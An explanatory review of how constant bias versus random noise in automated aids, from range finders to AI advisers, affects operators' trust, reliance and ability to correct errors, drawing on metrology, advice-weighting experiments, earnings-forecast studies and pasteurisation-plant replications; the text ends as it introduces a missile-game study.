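# Systematic and random error in automated aids: effects on operator trust and reliance

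## Systematic error, random error, trust and reliance

An automated aid is any system, from a simple instrument to an AI model, that gives a person an estimate, a recommendation, an alarm or a control action. The operator is the person who uses the aid and is responsible for the final decision. Two aids can do the same amount of damage while making quite different kinds of errors.

An operator might use either of two range finders, instruments that measure the distance to a target. The first always reads 10 metres too long, so it shows a target 200 metres away as 210 every time. The second is right on average but scatters by about 10 metres, so four readings of the same target might be 202, 186, 214 and 198. An operator who copies down the display does equally badly with either, at least on average squared error. But an operator who knows the first instrument can subtract 10 to get the true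 distance, while no fixed adjustment does that for the second. This raises two questions, which could have different answers: does the operator do better with the first range finder in practice, and does the operator trust it more?

### Bias, noise and errors of a recognisable kind

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for these two faults. JCGM, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats the measurement. Random error is the component that varies unpredictably. Together they make up the whole error, so for any aid that gives a number:

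reading = true value + *b* + *e*

Here *b* is the systematic error, or bias, and *e* is the random error, or noise, which changes from case to case and averages to zero. The first range finder has *b* = 10 and no noise. The second has *b* = 0 and an *e* whose typical size is 10. Most real aids have some of each. (Strictly, metrologists keep the word "bias" for an estimate of the systematic error. Writers on automated aids use it for the error itself, but the stricter usage is a useful reminder that an operator only ever corrects by an estimate.)

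An error that "varies predictably" may be a constant offset, which is the easiest kind to learn, or it may change with the quantity being measured. A range finder that reads 5 per cent long is 10 metres out at 200 metres and 25 metres out at 500, and an operator who knew the rule could correct for that too.

The two kinds of error also differ in how an operator could discover them. Noise makes repeated measurements of the same target disagree, so an operator can detect it without knowing the true distance. Repetition doesn't reveal the first range finder's bias, because its readings all agree. The operator can find the missing 10 metres only by comparing the readings with an outside measurement, such as one from a tape measure. JCGM notes that a systematic error can be known or unknown, and that a correction can compensate for a known one. In most work with aids, the outside comparison has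 to come from feedback, meaning information about the true answer after the decision.

Some errors fit neither description well. A range finder, for example, might be accurate except through glass, where it returns the distance to the pane. The operator can recognise these cases, ignore the readings in them, and use the others as they are. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn errors of this sort, using the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Paid online workers played an assembly-line game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. For each object, they could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and the button paid nothing, so accepting every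 judgement was profitable only if Marvin was right more than four times in five.

In one version, Marvin erred only on small circles, and one participant learned this unevenly. After a costly mistake, this worker began to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override Marvin on those too, slipped again on a red one, and finally overrode Marvin on small circles of any colour. Most of this worker's wrong decisions came before round 45. Across participants, the gap between actual and best possible earnings shrank with practice, and scores were higher when the error boundary was simpler to describe. The groups were small, with 25 workers hired per condition, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the bottom quarter of performers to remove careless ones, which probably makes the learning look somewhat better than it was.

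The error pattern an operator faces depends partly on what the operator can see. If the glass is too clean to notice, the third range finder's mistakes look random. Bansal and colleagues make this point about machine-learning systems. When the AI uses features that the person has no access to, cases that differ for the AI look identical to the person, who cannot tell why it sometimes fails. An error that an engineer with the full specification might class as perfectly regular would still look random to the operator.

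### Trust and reliance

An operator's trust in an aid is distinct from their reliance on it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the extent to which the operator acts on the aid's output in place of their own judgement or control. The review separates the two using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour. Workload, self-confidence and the effort of setting up the aid can also affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator who fully trusts an automatic controller may still run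 the plant by hand because there is no time to engage it.

Definitions of trust differ. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. It too distinguishes trust from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice.

An operator can rely almost completely on an aid while having little trust in its raw output. The operator of the biased range finder, for example, may not trust the display because it has never shown the right distance. The same operator may still consult it for every target, subtract 10, and never judge a distance by eye.

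A known bias in the aid makes reliance hard to measure. Suppose the operator knows that a display reads 10 metres too high, sees a reading of 210, and answers 200. The operator may have subtracted the 10 metres, or may have guessed 190 by eye and split the difference. In the first case the operator corrects the output for its expected bias and then uses it in full; in the second, the operator discounts the output by giving it less weight. An experimenter needs a series of answers to tell correction from discounting. If the next reading is 50 metres higher and the operator's own guess hasn't changed, the answer will rise by 50 metres under correction and by 25 under discounting. An experimenter who scores reliance only by how close the final answer is to the aid's output will record an operator who corrects as partly ignoring the aid, even though that operator relies on it entirely.

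Trust ratings predict reliance only loosely, even where there is no known bias to correct. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the system more also followed its recommendations more, with a correlation of .425. Trust ratings therefore accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how far participants followed the recommendations. Imprecise ratings surely explain some of the remainder, and the result comes from one task, but it would be rash to infer reliance from a trust questionnaire.

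Reliance also comes in degrees. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed railway signallers at four British signalling centres who worked with an automatic system that sets train routes from the timetable. Signallers seldom switch this system off altogether. They commonly disable it over one section of track, or set a route themselves before the system does. Balfe and colleagues point out that laboratory studies typically offer participants a choice between automation on and automation off. With only those options, participants cannot use an aid while adjusting for its faults.

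Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the aid can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the aid's capability and distrust when it falls short. These can lead to overreliance and underreliance, which older work calls misuse and disuse. Their example of overreliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For underreliance they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit. They add that trust should be specific to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. The range finder that fails through glass requires this kind of trust, because its reliability depends on where it is used.

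A constant bias complicates calibrating trust, because the aid's capability depends on what the operator does with its output. If a range finder always reads 10 metres too high, the raw reading is wrong but subtracting 10 gives the exact distance. An operator who sees 210 and writes it down relies on the display too much, and one who puts the instrument away and guesses by eye relies on it too little. The raw and corrected readings warrant different levels of trust, and researchers can't tell from a single rating of trust in "the range finder" which of them the operator had in mind.

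### Predictability and accuracy

Accuracy is how close the aid's output is to the truth. Predictability is how well the operator can say in advance what the aid will do, including how it will err. The first range finder is always wrong, but it is perfectly predictable. An aid that gives the correct answer 95 times in 100 is usually accurate, but if nobody can foresee its failures, it is unpredictable in the cases where prediction matters.

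Theorists have long treated predictability as a distinct component of trust. In 1985, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed that trust in close personal relationships rests first on predictability (how well one can anticipate a partner's behaviour), then on dependability and finally on faith. Bonnie Muir later applied this scheme to machines. Lee and Moray grouped the grounds for trusting automation under performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), and Lee and See list predictability under performance, alongside reliability and ability. Balfe and colleagues gave signallers a questionnaire with separate items for predictability, reliability and competence. They found that understanding of the system was the strongest dimension of trust, whereas laboratory work had usually pointed to reliability and competence. The setting may partly explain the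 difference, because a safety-critical railway system has to be highly reliable before anyone installs it, so reliability may have varied too little to matter.

These grounds conflict for a constantly biased aid. The operator can fully anticipate its behaviour, which should raise trust, but its raw output is always wrong, which should lower trust. Because the grounds are unweighted, we can't tell from them which effect is stronger. Lee and See interpret the evidence as showing that the effect of a fault on trust depends as much on its predictability as on its size, and that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant error. They base this comparison on two studies of simulated control tasks, which is limited evidence for a general rule.

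Predictable faults may also be easier to work around, regardless of their effect on trust. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a report from a research programme on explainable AI, describes a combat game in which the researchers had planted specific failures in the participants' AI. One AI stopped attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood this fault could prevent it by using their own units to draw enemies out of that quadrant. The report suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better partner than a complex and more capable one. Lee and See had raised this trade-off years earlier as a question for research. The participants' ability to avoid a planted fault is some evidence for the idea, but it is not a direct comparison between a simple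 AI and a capable one.

### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that people learn a constant bias and compensate for it, since a few comparisons with the truth should be enough to learn an error that never changes. Lee and See report that trust declines under a chronic fault only until operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. If this expectation is right, operators should perform better with a biased aid than with a noisy one that would impair performance equally if uncorrected, and their trust in the biased aid should hold up or recover with practice.

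The other expectation is that people fail to notice the bias and absorb it into their own decisions. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, describe managing an aid's errors as a process of detecting, understanding and correcting them. A constant bias could make any of these steps fail. The operator may not detect it because the readings agree with one another. An operator who sees a miss may blame their own aim or bad luck. An operator who has worked out that the instrument reads long still needs to know by how much to correct it.

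Trust may make operators less likely to detect an aid's errors. In *Show me the evidence*, participants who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −.29), and one who distrusted it said they "had to check what it claimed". If operators trust an aid more when it behaves consistently, and check it less when they trust it, then a consistent bias is more likely to go unnoticed, even though its consistency makes it correctable.

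Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, consider much the same two possibilities for conversational AI. People who use an assistant repeatedly might adapt to its accuracy and grow sceptical where it errs. Or their reliance might have little to do with its accuracy, because its agreeable manner and confident tone win them over.

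The two expectations imply different final answers from operators. If a target is at 200 metres and the display always shows 210, operators who compensate will give answers centred on 200, while those who absorb the bias will give answers centred on or near 210. Operators who sense that something is off and discount the aid, relying on it less, would give answers somewhere in between and would also lose some of the good information in the readings.

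## What an operator can gain from a constant bias

An operator can subtract a known bias, give the aid less weight, or copy the display. Simple algebra gives the error that remains after each choice, and therefore the most an operator could gain from knowing how an aid errs. This maximum is a benchmark for the experiments. The analysis applies only to aids that display a number, because an alarm that either sounds or stays silent has no offset to subtract.

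### The two parts of squared error

In any one case, the aid's error is *b* + *e*, the bias plus the noise. Its square is *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². Over many cases the middle term averages to zero, because *b* never changes and *e* averages to zero. The average of *e*² is the variance of the noise, σ². The aid's mean squared error, *M*, is therefore

*M* = *b*² + σ²

In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman calls this equation "completely trivial" but extremely important. Noise counts in the equation on the same basis as bias, which people already know is a big problem.

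The biased range finder has *M* = 10² + 0 = 100. The noisy one, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 metres, has *M* = 0 + 10² = 100. A mixed instrument, with a bias of 8 metres and noise with a standard deviation of 6 metres, has *M* = 8² + 6² = 100. An operator who copies the reading from any of these will have a root mean squared error of 10 metres.

### Averaging treats bias and noise alike

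Most operators also have some judgement of their own. Suppose that an operator's estimates by eye are right on average, with variance *s*², and that their errors have nothing to do with the aid's errors. The operator gives the display a weight of *w* and their own estimate the remaining 1 − *w*. If *u* is the error of the estimate by eye, the error of the final answer is *w*(*b* + *e*) + (1 − *w*)*u*. Squaring this and averaging over many cases removes the cross term, which leaves

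expected squared error = *w*²*M* + (1 − *w*)²*s*²

The bias and the noise enter this formula only through *M*, so the split between them does not affect the result. If *s* is 10 and the operator weights the two sources equally, the expected squared error is 25 + 25 = 50, and its root is 7.1 metres, for the biased, noisy and mixed range finders alike.

The best weight to give a display is *s*²/(*M* + *s*²), which also depends on the display only through *M*. An operator who estimates accurately (*s* = 5) should give any of these displays a weight of 0.2 and will be about 4.5 metres out. An operator who estimates poorly (*s* = 20) should give it 0.8 and will be about 8.9 metres out. Knowing that the error is constant doesn't help either operator if all they do is choose a weight.

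This equivalence holds only for single distances. When the operator adds up many readings, the bias accumulates while the noise partly cancels. When the operator subtracts one reading from another to find how much further away one target is, the biased range finder gives the exact answer because the 10-metre bias cancels. The noisy range finder is less accurate here than on a single distance, because the difference between two of its readings has a standard deviation of 14.1 metres.

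### Subtracting a known bias

An operator who knows *b* can subtract it from every reading, which reduces the aid's squared error from *b*² + σ² to σ². For the biased range finder, the squared error falls from 100 to zero. The noisy range finder has no bias to subtract, so its operator can do no better than the 7.1-metre error that remains after averaging.

With the mixed range finder, subtracting the 8-metre bias leaves a squared error of 36, or an error of 6 metres. The operator can then average the corrected reading with their own estimate. The best weight for the display rises from 0.5 to 0.74, and the final error falls to 5.1 metres. A known bias is therefore a reason to correct the display and then give it more weight, not less.

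Statisticians face the same choice when they use AI predictions. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) simulates trials in which an AI predicts each participant's outcome and the analyst uses the predictions to estimate a treatment's effect more precisely. One method subtracts the raw prediction from the outcome. When the AI's bias is about as large as the standard deviation of the outcomes, this method gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the AI would. Other methods first calibrate the predictions, which absorbs the bias into the intercept, the constant term of a regression. Their precision stays the same at every simulated bias, from zero to one standard deviation. An operator has to learn the correction that a regression makes automatically from the outcomes.

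### Learning how much to subtract

Suppose that after each case the operator finds out the exact distance. The aid's error in that case is then plain to see, and after *n* cases the operator can average the *n* errors and subtract the average from the next reading. The average is not exactly *b*, because it contains some leftover noise with a variance of σ²/*n*. The next reading also has fresh noise of its own. The expected squared error after this correction is

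σ² + σ²/*n*

For the mixed range finder after nine cases, the squared error is 36 + 4 = 40, compared with 100 for an operator who copies the display and 36 for one who knows the bias exactly. Most of the gain comes early, with the squared error falling to 72 after one case of feedback and 45 after four. The purely biased range finder is easier to correct because one comparison gives the full 10-metre bias, although the operator would need at least a second comparison to see that the error is constant.

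Correcting for a learned bias can also increase error. Subtracting the average error helps only if *n* is greater than σ²/*b*², so an operator needs a long record to correct an aid with a small bias and a lot of noise. For example, an aid with a bias of 2 and a noise variance of 96 again has *M* = 100. The correction raises the squared error to about 107 after nine cases, and helps only after more than 24. It never helps with the noisy range finder, which has no bias. Subtracting the average of nine errors there raises the squared error from 100 to 111.

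A careful operator could limit this damage by checking how much the errors scatter. Nine errors that average 8 with a standard deviation of 6 have a standard error of 2, so the bias is almost certainly real. Nine errors that average 2 with a standard deviation of 9.8 have a standard error of 3.3, so the operator cannot distinguish that average from zero. Subtracting only half of a doubtful average is a reasonable hedge. In the example with a bias of 2, it gives an expected squared error of 99.7 after nine cases, which is no worse than making no correction.

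These figures are for an operator with a perfect memory and good arithmetic who gets exact feedback on every case. Learning takes longer if the feedback has its own random error. If the feedback is biased, the operator learns the wrong correction, and more cases won't fix it. For example, a tape measure that reads 2 metres short would lead the operator to subtract 12 metres from the biased range finder's readings instead of 10. If the aid's bias drifts, old cases become misleading, so the operator has to average only a few recent ones, which gives a noisier estimate.

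### Without feedback, the bias could be the operator's

An operator who never learns the true distance can still compare the display with their own estimate. So far that estimate has been treated as unbiased, but people's judgements are often biased. If the operator's estimates have a bias of *c*, the gap between the display and the estimate averages *b* − *c* over many cases.

Suppose a display's distance readings average 10 metres more than the operator's own estimates. The display may read 10 metres too high, in which case the operator should subtract 10 metres from each reading. Or the display may be accurate and the operator may underestimate distances by 10 metres, in which case the readings need no correction. Or each may be off by 5 metres in opposite directions. More cases will give a more precise measure of the average gap, but they won't help the operator choose between these explanations,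 because the gap would be the same under all three.

Subtracting the whole average gap between the display and the operator's own estimates makes the two match on average, but it also transfers any bias in those estimates to the display. If the display was accurate and the operator's estimates were biased by 10 metres, the correction raises the display's squared error from 0 to 100. An operator can also miss a real bias in the aid by sharing it. If both overestimate distances in fog by 10 metres, the average gap is zero and the operator has no reason to suspect an error.

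An operator who knew their own eye was unbiased could learn the aid's bias from the gap alone. With *s* = 10, the average gap over 25 cases would give the constant range finder's bias to within about 2 metres. But it's hard to see how anyone could know their eye was unbiased without earlier feedback.

### Equal cost depends on the measure

The biased and noisy range finders have the same mean squared error, but they differ on other measures. The biased one is always out by 10 metres, while the noisy one makes both large and small errors, and squaring gives the large ones much more weight. If the noise is Gaussian (follows the bell curve), the noisy range finder's mean absolute error is only about 8 metres. Raising that to 10 would require a standard deviation of 12.5 metres, which would increase the mean squared error from 100 to 157.

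The difference is even larger if the task has a tolerance, so that answers close enough to the true value count as hits and all others as misses. The biased range finder always hits with a tolerance of 12 metres and never does with a tolerance of 8. The table gives the results for an operator who copies the display and for one who averages it equally with their own unbiased estimate, whose errors are also Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 metres.

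| Measure | Biased, copied | Noisy, copied | Biased, averaged | Noisy, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 10 m | 10 m | 7.1 m | 7.1 m |
| Mean absolute error | 10 m | 8.0 m | 5.8 m | 5.6 m |
| Within 12 m of the truth | 100% | 77% | 92% | 91% |
| Within 8 m of the truth | 0% | 58% | 72% | 74% |

Averaging the aid's estimate with the operator's own removes most of the difference between the aids on every measure, because the operator's errors add random variation to the constant offset. The choice of measure therefore matters most when participants follow the aid closely. An experimenter who matches two aids on squared error and then scores participants on hits within 8 metres gives the noisy aid a large advantage.

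When a biased aid and an unbiased aid are matched on hit rate, the biased aid needs some noise too. Without noise it would always hit or always miss, and no amount of Gaussian noise gives an unbiased aid either of those hit rates. Aids matched this way can still differ in mean squared error. An aid with a bias of 10 metres and noise of 2 metres is within 12 metres of the truth 84 per cent of the time, and so is an unbiased aid with noise of 8.5 metres, but their mean squared errors are 104 and about 72 square metres. If participants did better with one of these aids, a reader would need to know the scoring rule before drawing any conclusion about how they handled bias.

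The tolerance also affects what an operator can learn. Suppose the only feedback is "hit" or "miss". With a tolerance of 12, an operator who copies the biased range finder hits every time and has nothing to correct. With a tolerance of 8, the same operator misses every time, which shows that something is wrong but not whether the readings are too long or too short.

### People tend to average

It is better to subtract a known bias from an aid's output, but laboratory studies suggest that people tend to average the output with their own estimate. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, a *Management Science* paper, participants in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. For some predictions they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They would have done best to depart from the algorithm in those cases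 and follow it in the rest. Instead, they tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with roughly the same weight throughout. The paper calls this "naïve advice weighting". It made people follow the algorithm too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, and it raised prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

Averaging leaves a predictable amount of bias in the final answer. If the operator's own estimate is unbiased and the display, given a weight of *w*, has a bias of *b*, the answer has an average bias of *w* times *b*. Only a weight of zero removes the bias, and it also discards the aid's information. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates that people revising a forecast after advice from a single source gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI, 0.55 to a personal AI and 0.55 to a human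 expert. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.79 for the company's AI. At weights of 0.55 to 0.65, an operator of the biased range finder would give answers 5.5 to 6.5 metres too long on average.

These weights are sensible for someone who can only average. With *M* = 100 and *s* = 10, a weight of 0.55 gives a squared error of 50.5, while the best possible weight gives 50. The operator would gain much more by subtracting the constant bias of 10 than by fine-tuning the weight.

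People give advice less weight when it is plainly poor. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked online participants to count the people in photographs of crowds. Participants made a guess, saw advice, and guessed again. In the third experiment, the advice was correct for half of the pictures and double the correct number for the other half. Participants gave the inflated advice about 0.11 less weight, on a scale where 1 means adopting the advice in full. The reduction was larger, at more than 0.14, when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm instead of a crowd of other people.

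Reducing the weight on advice from 0.5 to 0.36 removes little of the bias. If a picture shows 400 people, a participant guesses 400 and the inflated advice is 800, the final answer is 600 with a weight of 0.5 and 544 with a weight of 0.36. Someone who knew that the advice was double the truth would halve it and answer 400. However, no single correction would have worked throughout the experiment, because half of the advice was accurate. The experiment is evidence that people discount advice that looks wrong to them, but it does not show whether they would correct a constant bias.

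The usual measure of reliance on advice would have trouble detecting such a correction. Bogert and colleagues use "weight on advice", the distance from the first answer to the final one, divided by the distance from the first answer to the advice. Suppose an operator guesses 205 metres by eye, sees a reading of 210, subtracts the known bias of 10 and answers 200. The reading is 5 metres above the first guess, and the final answer is 5 metres below it. Their printed formula uses absolute distances, so it gives this operator a score of 1, the same as for copying the display. A signed version gives −1, and researchers who set negative scores to zero, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* does for one of its measures, would record no reliance. A regression fitted to a series of answers avoids the problem because the correction appears in the intercept.

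Instructions can move people away from averaging. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports two remedies. Showing participants which features the algorithm used, without revealing the algorithm itself, cut prediction error by 25 per cent. Steering them to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm cut it by 34 per cent. The second remedy is close to subtracting a bias, since the person starts from the algorithm's number and adjusts it for what they know. It was probably harder, because the useful adjustment varied by product, whereas a constant bias needs the same adjustment every time.

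### Earnings forecasts as a field case

Company earnings forecasts come from people rather than automated aids, but investors can likewise detect and correct a constant bias, because they can compare a manager's forecast of quarterly earnings per share with the figure the company later announces. *Management Forecast Consistency* (Hilary, Hsu and Wang, 2014) describes a manager whose forecasts are always 3 cents too low and another whose forecasts are 1 cent too low half the time and 1 cent too high the other half. The consistent manager's forecasts have nine times the squared error of the other's. But once investors add 3 cents to each of them, they are perfect, while the other manager's forecasts are still off by 1 cent because they have no constant bias to correct.

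Averaging a biased forecast with one's own estimate can move the estimate in the wrong direction. In one example, investors expect earnings of $0.50 a share, and a manager whose forecasts are consistently 3 cents too low forecasts $0.48. Investors who know about this bias add 3 cents to the forecast and raise their expectation to $0.51. Any weighted average of $0.48 and $0.50 would lower their expectation, because an average lies between the two numbers and the corrected forecast is above both.

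Hilary and colleagues tested whether consistent or accurate managers have more influence, using 6,813 quarterly forecasts from 2002 to 2010. Each came from a chief executive who had issued forecasts for at least six of the previous eight quarters. They rated executives as consistent if their past errors varied less than those of the analysts' consensus, and as accurate if they had beaten the consensus more than half the time. Then they measured how strongly share prices and analysts' own forecasts responded to the news in each new forecast, after subtracting the executive's predictable bias. The effect of consistency was about two to five times as large as that of accuracy, and once they controlled for consistency, the effect of accuracy was usually no longer statistically significant. Consistency had a stronger effect where the bias was larger and so easier to notice.

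Hilary and Hsu's *Analyst Forecast Consistency* finds the same pattern among professional analysts. Those with more consistent errors moved prices more and were less likely to be demoted. Some analysts bias their forecasts downwards on purpose to make their errors more consistent. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Analyst Forecasts*, an interview with Hilary about that research, low forecasts also help analysts get information from a company's management, because companies like to beat expectations. In the terms of the benchmark, the analyst accepts a larger *b* to get a smaller σ, which benefits any reader who corrects the forecast for its bias.

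This is better evidence of correction than the photograph experiment provides, but it is indirect. A share price combines the decisions of many investors, so a few large ones who correct for the bias could account for much of the response. Consistent executives may also differ from others in ways that the study did not control for. The investors had money at stake, a record of past errors and the true answer every quarter, so operators will probably not correct for a bias much better than these investors did. Even in this setting, Hilary and colleagues found that institutional investors and experienced analysts responded more to consistency, while retail investors and inexperienced analysts gave more weight to accuracy.

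## Control tasks with constant and variable machine error

An operator who shares control with a machine has to notice its error and compensate for it while the task is running, whereas investors have months between forecasts to work out a manager's bias. Researchers have compared constant and variable machine errors in such control tasks, mainly using a simulated dairy plant and a video game.

### A pasteurisation plant with a faulty pump

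Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, asked operators to run a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. The operators could leave the pump to an automatic controller or run it by hand, and the experimenters gave the pump and its display various faults. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, later rebuilt the plant in software and repeated the experiment. (This is Jieun Lee, not the Lee of Lee and See.)

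In Lee's version, raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. A valve then sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator adjusts the heating by hand. For the pump, the operator either types in a target rate or switches to the automatic controller, which matches the rate to the inflow of raw milk. The score is the percentage of milk leaving the main vat that is properly pasteurised. The operator also has to keep the main vat at around 500 litres, because the plant shuts down if the vat runs dry.

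The pump responded to a target rate in one of three ways. An exact pump delivered that rate, and a pump with a constant error delivered 10 per cent more. A pump with a variable error delivered a rate drawn at random from a bell curve centred on the target, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The display of the pump rate was likewise accurate, 10 per cent too high, or randomly wrong. Lee followed Muir and Moray in combining each kind of pump with each kind of display, which made nine versions of the plant.

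Some of these versions look the same on the display. Suppose the operator asks for a flow of 100 and the display consistently shows 110. If the pump is running 10 per cent fast and the display is accurate, the operator should ask for about 91. If the pump is exact and the display reads 10 per cent high, the operator should change nothing. The operator can tell the two cases apart only by the level in the main vat, which a fast pump gradually drains.

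Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. This suggests that operators would trust a machine less for having a constant bias, even if they compensated for it fully and lost no output.

Operators who distrusted one function of an automatic component also trusted another function of the same component less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component. Lee and See recommend that trust be specific to each function, but these operators' trust was specific only to each component. An operator whose pump runs fast might therefore come to doubt the pump's accurate display, which would show how much to correct.

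Operators used the automation when they trusted it and preferred to do the job by hand when they didn't. Switching to manual control gives up whatever the automatic controller does well, whereas correcting the machine keeps it. Muir and Moray also found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, which again makes a constant error easier to miss.

### A small variable error against a larger constant one

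According to Lee's account of Muir and Moray's experiments, trust grew over repeated runs when the pump was exact or had a constant error, but not when its error was variable. Lee and See concluded from studies of this kind that a small fault with unpredictable results reduces trust more than a large constant error does. Muir and Moray's experiments firmly support only a difference in how trust develops. They do not establish that operators lost more trust to a small variable error than to a larger constant one, and Muir and Moray do not make that comparison in their summary of their findings. Lee and See's claim is therefore best treated as unconfirmed.

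Lee's replication compares a constant pump error of 10 per cent with a variable one of 2 per cent. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba trained for at least eight sessions and then ran each version of the plant four times. Lee told them that equipment problems might affect some plants, but not what the problems were. After every run, they marked their trust in the pump on a 100-millimetre line. Lee dropped the data from three students who failed to maintain the vat and crashed the plant. This left nine operators and may have removed those who coped worst with the faults.

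The table gives the average trust and score for each kind of error, calculated from Lee's means for the nine versions.

| Measure | No error | Constant error | Variable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, by pump error | 80.3 | 76.3 | 80.3 |
| Score, by pump error | 95.1 | 90.8 | 94.9 |
| Trust, by display error | 83.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 |
| Score, by display error | 93.5 | 94.4 | 92.8 |

Average trust in the pump did not fit Lee and See's claim that variable error lowers trust more than constant error. Operators trusted the pump with the small variable error as much as the exact one, and the pump with the constant error slightly less, although the effect of pump error on trust was not statistically significant. For the display, variable error lowered trust more than constant error on average, but only the difference between the accurate display and the variable one was significant, so the display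 results don't settle the question either.

The change in trust over time also differed from the original. Trust rose between the first and fourth runs with the exact pump (from 77.5 to 81.7) and with the variable pump (from 76.9 to 80.4), but Lee reports no rise with the constant error. The evidence for this pattern is poor. The test was barely significant, and Lee also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, that favoured no difference between the pumps by about 100 to 1. It would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from the direction of the trend in either study.

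The two errors were not designed to affect performance equally. A constant error of 10 per cent has 25 times the mean squared error of a variable error of 2 per cent, and operators scored about four points lower with it. Lee suggests that the lower score may have reduced their trust. The comparison is a fair test of Lee and See's claim, which is about a large constant error, but it can't show which error would reduce trust more if both lowered scores equally.

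The scores are more informative about whether operators corrected for the error. An operator running the pump by hand could have cancelled the constant error by asking for about 9 per cent less, but on average the operators did not recover the lost score. They did worst, at 88.3, with the fast pump and the display that showed the size of the error correctly. Their scores in that version also varied far more than with a faultless plant (a standard deviation of 14.3 compared with 3.5), so some people apparently coped well and others badly. Part of the reason may be that three operators used only manual control and three used only the automatic controller, which sets the pump target itself and so leaves the operator no number to correct.

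The faults barely changed how much the operators relied on the automatic controller. They used it 60 to 68 per cent of the time in all nine versions, compared with an average of about 12 per cent in Muir and Moray's experiment. Some operators stayed in one mode throughout, so this measure was unlikely to show a difference between constant and variable errors.

An earlier process-control experiment, by Lee and Moray in 1992, offers somewhat better evidence that operators get used to a lasting fault. According to Lee's summary, trust fell to its lowest when the fault began, then partly recovered while the fault continued. This recovery fits the expectation that operators learn to accommodate a chronic fault, but rising trust alone does not show that they were correcting for it.

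### Predictability, dependability and faith

Muir's theory of trust, adapted from that of Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, is one reason to expect operators to prefer a constant error to a variable one. She predicted that trust in an unfamiliar machine would rest first on predictability, then, with experience, on dependability (how far the operator can count on the machine as a whole), and finally on faith that the machine will cope with situations the operator hasn't yet seen. If she is right, new users should judge a machine largely by whether they can predict what it will do, so a constant error should reduce their trust only slightly.

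Muir and Moray found the reverse order. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. In Lee's study, dependability was the best predictor at all four points examined, from the first use of the automatic pump to the end of a session with a faultless plant. On its own, it accounted for 86 to 92 per cent of the variation in overall trust, compared with 42 to 83 per cent for predictability and 26 to 69 per cent for faith. In a further replication with engineering students, dependability was again the main predictor at most points, although faith replaced it among students who felt they understood how all the plant's subsystems worked.

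These figures come from only nine operators. At two of the four points, their ratings of predictability and dependability were so closely correlated that a regression could not properly separate them. The questionnaire may also have favoured dependability. "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" is hard to tell apart from "To what extent do you trust the pump?", so operators were likely to answer both similarly.

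The replication's result on dependability bears only indirectly on constant and random errors. The ratings behind it come from practice sessions and the fault-free version of the plant, so they can't show how operators weigh predictability once a machine starts making errors. They do weaken Muir's argument that a new user's trust begins with predictability, and so weaken one theoretical reason for expecting people to trust a consistently wrong aid.

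### A missile game with biased and random aim

The most direct comparison of constant and random error in a control task comes from a video game experiment. In *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2020), 30 participants, mostly postgraduate students, defended cities against falling missiles with the help of software agents that aimed on their behalf. *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same experiment further, and *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, 2021) reports more of the ratings.

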